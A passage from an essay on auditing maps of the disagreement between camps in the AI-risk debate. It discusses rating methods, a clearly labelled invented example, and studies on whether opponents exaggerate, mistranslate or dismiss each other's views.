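The next step is to split each entry into single claims and label each as a conclusion, a reason, a level of confidence or a crux. Some sentences contain claims about two camps. For example, Truong and colleagues' models extracted LeCun's statement that "AI doomers" expect one machine to take over suddenly. The entry may describe LeCun's belief accurately, but it is doubtful as a description of Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that the speed of progress matters much. LeCun should rate whether it accurately reports his belief, and the people he calls doomers should rate whether it accurately reports theirs.

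Several members of each camp would rate the claims, and anyone named in a claim would also rate that claim. It would be better to recruit members by asking what they think governments and companies should do, because people who dislike a camp's label might drop out if asked whether they belong to it. Asking about membership could have removed some of the most informative skeptics from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

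Before seeing any map, the members would write their own entries as a baseline, giving their conclusion, reasons, confidence and what would change their mind. Editors would cut both the members' and the mapmakers' entries to a similar length and remove jokes and insults. Raters would then see the entries mixed together, without knowing who wrote which, and say whether each claim states their own view. Asking whether they agree isn't enough, because the non-vegans in the British experiment agreed with arguments for veganism. Raters should also be able to say that they have no particular number in mind for their level of confidence, since some people who give a percentage in a survey probably don't.

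Each alleged crux needs its own counterfactual question, which raters should answer before reading the entry so that it can't influence their answers. The auditor could mix these questions with similar ones about beliefs that the map doesn't call cruxes. If raters say they would change their conclusion just as often over those beliefs, the alleged cruxes are no more decisive than the others.

The auditor also has to allow for the fact that errors cluster, because a careless mapmaker tends to make several. With 50 maps and 20 claims from each, there would be 1,000 claims, but they wouldn't carry as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. If the correlation between claims in the same map were 0.1, the effective number would be

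1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345

With an error rate of 20%, the margin would still be about four percentage points either way, before allowing for disagreement among the raters.

A smaller version would take little work. The doctoral students judged 200 chains from 30 summaries, so an auditor could send each podcast guest about seven chains and ask whether the chains are right. Because the interview may be years old, the auditor should ask separately whether the guest believed each chain then and whether they believe it now.

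### An entry that passes on position and fails on crux

The Cosmos essay describes a camp that wants society to deploy AI, see what goes wrong and respond to specific harms. According to the essay, this camp thinks that nobody can say with any certainty what AI will be like even a few years from now, and that regulations are hard to undo. The essay treats the whole dispute over early regulation as one about how to reason under uncertainty, so a mapmaker might take unpredictability as the crux.

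Suppose an auditor asks 20 members of the camp about an entry based on that reading. All these ratings are invented:

| Claim | Kind | Members who say it fits them | Average for member-written entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should not require AI developers to get licences now | Conclusion | 18 of 20 (90%) | 88% |
| Nobody can predict AI's effects well enough to write good rules | Reason | 16 of 20 (80%) | 78% |
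| Early rules would very probably do more harm than good | Confidence | 14 of 20 (70%) | 74% |
| The camp would accept licensing if AI's effects became predictable | Crux | 5 of 20 (25%) | 70% |

On the first three claims, the entry averages 80%, the same as the entries members wrote themselves, so an auditor who checked only those claims would pass it. The small shortfall on confidence is not meaningful with so few raters, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true figure from 48% to 85%.

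The last row differs from the others because 15 of the 20 members still opposed licensing when asked to imagine that forecasters could reliably predict AI's harms three years ahead. The Wilson interval for the remaining 5 out of 20 is 11% to 47%, well below the baseline of 70%. Most members had named a different crux in their own entries, saying they would accept licensing if governments could quickly repeal a rule that turned out badly. The essay gave that reason next to the one the mapmaker chose.

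The choice would matter to anyone trying to win the camp over. A reader of the faulty entry might spend years improving forecasts of AI's harms but persuade only a quarter of the members. Proposing licences that expire after two years unless lawmakers renew them might persuade far more.

Averaging all four rows gives 66% for the entry and 78% for the members' own, which makes the entry look mildly inaccurate when it actually has a single serious mistake. Reporting a separate error rate for each kind of claim is better. Here, that would show no errors among the conclusions, reasons and confidence levels, and one error out of one crux.

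The members might also have split evenly, with nine naming predictability and nine naming repeal. Neither belief would then be the camp's crux, and an accurate entry would have to record that members oppose licensing for two reasons and would change their minds under different conditions.

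## Do maps drawn from inside one camp distort the other in a consistent direction?

To correct a particular map, readers need to know which way such maps usually err, and an error rate doesn't show that. If the errors go in random directions, readers can only trust the map less. But if supporters of a pause usually make their opponents sound more complacent than they are, readers can allow for that.

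Suppose a supporter of a pause writes an entry about someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and opposes a pause because they think governments would enforce it badly. Three hypotheses about how camps misread each other predict different mistakes in that entry.

Under the **exaggeration** hypothesis, mapmakers make the other camp look more extreme than it is. They would write, for example, that their opponents consider the risk negligible.

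The **translation** hypothesis is that mapmakers restate the other view in their own concepts and so get its crux wrong. For example, a mapmaker who wants a pause because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence might write that opponents reject a pause because they think alignment is easy. Those opponents may well be hopeful about alignment, but they would oppose a pause even without that hope. The hypothesis predicts that when mapmakers get the other camp's crux wrong, they will tend to put their own in its place.

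The **deficit** hypothesis is that mapmakers attribute the other camp's view to ignorance or bias. They would write, for instance, that an opponent hasn't read the research on alignment. This might be true, but it gives a cause of the belief instead of the opponent's reasons for it, so the opponent would find no reasons to endorse.

### Do opponents sound more extreme than they are?

The 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons tested directly for exaggeration, using students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War. Econlib's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes Clark McCauley's account of it, from a book on the accuracy of stereotypes. The students wrote statements they expected a typical hawk on campus to endorse, and others they expected a typical dove to endorse. New groups of hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements about their own side. They rejected statements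 mostly for being too extreme.

| Readers | Rejected as too extreme, written by opponents | Rejected as too extreme, written by their own side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 16 of 40 (40%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 12.5 points |
| Doves | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2.5 points |

The doves' difference amounts to a single statement. If the statements count as independent, its 95% range runs from about 15 points in one direction to 20 in the other, so it isn't evidence that hawks exaggerated. On these totals alone, the hawks' difference could also be due to chance, since its range runs from −8 to 33 points. McCauley writes that doves "significantly exaggerated" the typical hawk's extremity, so Dawes and colleagues presumably analysed more than the totals. But he calls the exaggeration overall "neither large nor consistent".

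Hawks also rejected more than a quarter of the statements that other hawks had written about them. At that rate, the 16 rejections of doves' statements are only five more than we would expect if hawks had written them, so the doves are not to blame for all 16.

A commenter at Econlib (2013) suggested that outsiders may accurately describe a somewhat different group from the one that uses the name. Doves might picture the people they would call hawks, while many milder people also call themselves hawks. Similarly, a skeptic asked about the pause camp may think of Yudkowsky and Soares and describe them well, although much of the camp is less certain of doom than those two.

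*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) found much clearer exaggeration. The participants were 2,212 American visitors to a psychology research website (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives). They completed a questionnaire about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. They answered some parts for themselves and others as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, on six-point scales.

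Participants got the direction of the differences right. Liberals do care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and conservatives care more about the other three. But participants expected the two sides to be 1.41 points apart on average, when the real gap was 0.57. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives were only 0.98 points apart.

The article also lists ten separate comparisons for its own sample, two for each concern. Averaging those gives slightly different figures, and shows who exaggerated most:

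| | Average gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|
| As liberals imagined it | 1.60 |
| As conservatives imagined it | 1.07 |
| As moderates imagined it | 0.99 |
| Real gap | 0.68 |
| Real gap between the most extreme | 1.00 |

Liberals made the largest errors when they guessed how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. But people also exaggerated their own side. Conservatives, for example, underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm. So a member of a camp might approve an exaggerated entry as a description of the *typical* member, even though it doesn't match their own views. Asking members about their own views avoids this problem.

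McCauley reports that Dawes and colleagues considered whether people might exaggerate because an extreme argument is easier to dismiss, or because signs of moderation are harder to take in. The results of Graham and colleagues fit the second explanation better, since moderates exaggerated too and presumably had less to gain by it. If the second explanation is right, a mapmaker who belongs to neither camp could still exaggerate both.

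The finding that liberals were least accurate is less certain. The participants were volunteers, and Graham and colleagues note that conservatives who live among liberals may understand them unusually well. The researchers found the same exaggeration when they compared the guesses with the real answers of 1,001 people in a national survey, but the guesses still came from the volunteers. The study has no well-known direct replication with new guessers.

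Yeomans, however, found that imitations of the other side's arguments were milder than the genuine ones, and Brand and colleagues found that no side was reliably better at imitating the other. Participants in both studies wrote arguments for the other side, while those in Graham and colleagues' study had to think about how the sides differ. A crux map also has to explain how the sides differ, so exaggeration is a real danger.

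### Who has to learn the other side's language?

Graham and colleagues cite earlier work by Chambers and Melnyk that fits the translation hypothesis well, because each side in a dispute described the other using the values that mattered to itself. Partisans in disputes over abortion and war thought their adversaries were motivated by opposition to the partisans' own core values, but the adversaries were promoting values of their own.

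People who speak the other camp's language should make this mistake less often. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call such fluency interactional expertise. Someone acquires it by talking at length with a group's members, without doing what they do, as a criminologist can learn to talk like a burglar. Collins and Evans have claimed that minorities tend to understand majorities better than majorities understand them, which is a general form of Caplan's prediction about libertarians.

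They test for this fluency with the Imitation Game. A judge from the target group sends written questions to a real member and a pretender, then says which is which and how sure they are. *Quantifying the Tacit* reports early trials with blind people, colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, and others between men and women, gay and straight people, and active Christians and secular students. The researchers calculate how well the pretenders did as

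pass rate = 1 − (confident right guesses − confident wrong guesses) / all guesses

If judges make 100 guesses, with 50 confident and right, 10 confident and wrong, and 40 unsure, the pass rate is 60%. It reaches 100% when confident guesses are wrong as often as they are right.

In *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (2021), Evans, Collins and colleagues had non-Christian students in seven European countries pretend to be active Christians. The students passed more than 90% of the time in Palermo and Wrocław, where Catholicism is part of everyday life, and between 50% and 75% of the time in Cardiff and Helsinki. In Rotterdam they passed 24% of the time, and 17% a year later. The researchers visited five cities twice, and the results were noticeably different the second time in Budapest and Trondheim.

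These results partly fit the claim about minorities. Non-Christians imitated Christians very well in Italy and Poland, where they are outnumbered, and less well in the more secular countries, where they belong to the majority. But the researchers never asked Christians to pass as non-Christians, so the study can't show which group understands the other better in any one city.

The Rotterdam results suggest that contact between groups matters more than their relative size. Cardiff is secular too, but non-Christians there were far better at passing as Christian. Evans and colleagues think some of their Dutch judges came from an orthodox Protestant community with its own newspaper, schools and political party, so outsiders seldom hear its members talk about their faith. Reisz (2011), in *Imitation of life* for Times Higher Education, described early trials at Cardiff in which straight students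 were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christian. Belonging to a majority evidently didn't stop the straight students from learning how a minority talks.

Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, go further and call the minority's advantage "illusory". They studied how players reveal their knowledge in these games and concluded that the difference depends on whether people actively maintain a group or merely belong to a category. Knowing how outsiders talk can help members maintain the group's boundary as well as cross it.

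#### Which AI camp is the minority?

The answer depends on where one looks. People who worry about AI takeover are probably outnumbered in most machine-learning departments, where they hear their colleagues' assumptions every day, while skeptics are outnumbered on LessWrong. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described a different imbalance, between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as biased decisions. They felt that even a conference meant for both fields leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

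In published research, AI safety and AI ethics are almost the same size. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by vocabulary and counted 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two.

Arminen and colleagues' distinction may suit AI strategy better than a head count. Supporters of a pause join organisations and argue about what separates them from everyone else, while many unconcerned engineers have never thought of themselves as a camp. That might give the pause camp more practice at describing its opponents, but also at repeating its own version of them. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptical and concerned groups recognised each other's themes about equally well, so there is no good reason yet to expect either side to have a large advantage.

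### Is the other side just uninformed?

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes skeptics from the viewpoint of someone firmly concerned about AI risk. It lists their objections and also sorts the skeptics themselves under headings such as "Wrong Experts" and "Ignorant of Literature". Yampolskiy argues that someone can know a lot about building AI but little about making it safe, and that many commentators seem unaware of the main arguments about risk.

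*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports evidence on this idea from a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 people who responded, about 10%, rated how well they knew various terms and how far they agreed with claims about AI.

Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety, and 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. The abstract makes the experts sound more ignorant than they were, which is the direction the deficit hypothesis predicts, though this is only one error.

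People who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

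Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who aren't worried also have less reason to study the subject. Suppose 20 of 100 experts are worried, for reasons unrelated to anything they have read on AI safety. Afterwards, 60% of the worried experts and 15% of the others study the field. Then 12 worried and 12 unworried experts know the field, while 8 worried and 68 unworried experts don't. Half of the informed experts are worried, compared with about 11% of the uninformed, even though studying the field changed nobody's mind.

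The survey's sample probably makes the correlation stronger. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in which Field did the project. They know the terms from their work, and they agreed much less than academics that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27 for academics. Field also warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

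A small experiment within the survey tested cause and effect better. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. A passage that takes under five minutes to read can't make up for years of unfamiliarity, so the result counts only a little against the deficit explanation. The skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues are a clearer counterexample because they stayed skeptical after weeks of reading and debate, though the institute had chosen them for their skepticism.

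A skeptic could use the same survey to write an equally unfair entry about the other camp. Concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so the skeptic could say that they worry because they don't understand the systems they fear. Most concerned participants would reject this, just as an unconcerned engineer would reject the claim that reading one more paper would change their mind.

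#### The charge of isolation

Critics of the concerned camp more often accuse it of reasoning in isolation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also created a risk that its members would come to think alike.

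*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects complaints that the AI ethics and alignment communities make about each other. In these complaints, each side attributes the other's beliefs to faults in the people who hold them. Ethics researchers describe alignment researchers as a cloistered group of highly educated, affluent white men whose backgrounds blind them to harms that other people suffer. Some also trace the whole alignment agenda to a corrupt ideology. Some people in alignment, meanwhile, have dismissed the ethics researchers' concerns as arguments about status.

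Bristow and colleagues present these descriptions as stereotypes and stress that the camps overlap and disagree internally. They think a more basic difference is how likely each camp believes uncontrollable AI to be. Members of both camps could endorse a description of that difference, because it states what they believe about AI.

Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that both camps are isolated. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety specialists, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. Without the 200 best-connected authors, the order reversed, with 80.2% for safety and 82.4% for ethics. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Co-authorship is also only a rough guide to isolation, since people can read work by researchers they never write with, and the analysis leaves out the forums where much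 of the argument about AI risk happens.

### Sorting the AI cases

The table below sorts the disputes over AI by the hypothesis that best fits each one. "More worried" means the writer was more worried about losing control of AI than the people described.

| Description | Writer's position | What it did | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger on MacAskill | More worried | Turned a 1–10% risk into confidence that things would be fine | Exaggeration |
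| Collier on Yudkowsky | Less worried | Said he considers present alignment work "irrelevant" | Exaggeration |
| Wentworth on Christiano | More worried | Turned "easier to check than to make" into "easy to check" | Exaggeration or translation |
| Wentworth on Yudkowsky | Less worried | Put the crux in whether AI shares human concepts | Translation |
| Collier on Yudkowsky and Soares | Less worried | Made their case depend on an intelligence explosion | Translation |
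| Alexander on Narayanan and Kapoor | More worried | Expected self-improving AI to be central for them too | Translation |
| Yampolskiy on skeptics | More worried | Blamed missing knowledge for much of their skepticism | Deficit |
| Ethics researchers on alignment researchers | Less worried | Blamed narrow backgrounds and ideology | Deficit |
| Alignment researchers on ethics researchers | More worried | Treated their concerns as arguments about status | Deficit |

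Each kind of error occurs in both camps' maps. The more worried camp exaggerates how calm the other is, and the less worried camp exaggerates how much the other despairs.

The pattern is clearest in the translation errors, where writers usually misplaced a crux that was important to them. Self-improving AI was a crux for Alexander, and the speed of progress mattered to Collier's own view. Wentworth's deltas must follow a similar pattern, since each starts from one of his own beliefs. The skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues may have made a similar error when they attributed to the concerned group an argument for caution that works even if the risk is tiny.

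Interviews by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, show how easily this can happen. The five interviewees were relatively optimistic about AI safety and included Christiano, Shah and the economist Robin Hanson. All five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump, and several thought people would fix problems as they appeared. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, called this "a pretty big crux around the optimism view" and contrasted it with MIRI's expectation of fast, possibly discontinuous progress.

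That may well be right about the optimists. But a mapmaker could then assume that sudden progress is a crux for MIRI too, and Harms's reply to Collier indicates that it isn't. One side's conclusion can depend on a belief that matters little to the other's. The optimists were poorly placed to catch such a mistake, since many told AI Impacts they didn't understand MIRI's views well.

A commenter on the write-up also worried that calling the researchers optimists exaggerated their confidence. Readers would think they saw almost no danger, when Shah's 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention left a 10% chance that it wouldn't. Bergal had reported the number accurately, so the commenter was objecting to the impression the label left.

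### Why these cases can't settle it

Nine descriptions are too few to establish a consistent direction, and they aren't independent. Wentworth wrote two of them and Collier another two, while three concern Yudkowsky or the book he wrote with Soares. One person's habits could therefore look like those of a whole camp.

The hypotheses are also flexible enough to fit many cases after the fact. Changing "easier" to "easy" makes Christiano's view more extreme, but Wentworth also treated the belief as Christiano's crux, so the case fits either hypothesis. In a fair test, people would classify the errors by rules written in advance, without knowing the mapmaker's camp.

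Even the pattern in the translation errors depends on how often it would occur by chance. Suppose a mapmaker who gets the crux wrong picks at random from five beliefs, one of which is the mapmaker's own crux. Four mistakes in a row would then land on the mapmaker's own crux with a probability of

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

But people mostly write about disagreements that touch on what they care about. If that alone gives each mistaken crux an 80% chance of being the mapmaker's own, the probability that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the pattern is unremarkable. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

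Relying on complaints makes exaggeration look more common than it is, because people are quicker to object to being made to sound extreme than to being made to sound sensible. Suppose 20 entries exaggerate a camp's view and 20 soften it. If members object to half of the exaggerated entries and a tenth of the softened ones, there will be ten complaints about exaggeration and two about softening, even though the two errors are equally common.

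Graham and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. A researcher could ask members of each AI camp for their estimate of the risk, the policy they want and what would change their minds, then ask them to answer again as a typical member of the other camp. If both camps overestimate the gap between them, the error is exaggeration. If people who guess the other camp's crux wrongly name their own more often than they would by picking at random from the beliefs under discussion, the error is translation. To detect a deficit error, the researcher would also need to ask people to explain in their own words why the other camp disagrees, then count how many answers give a reason and how many only name a fault.
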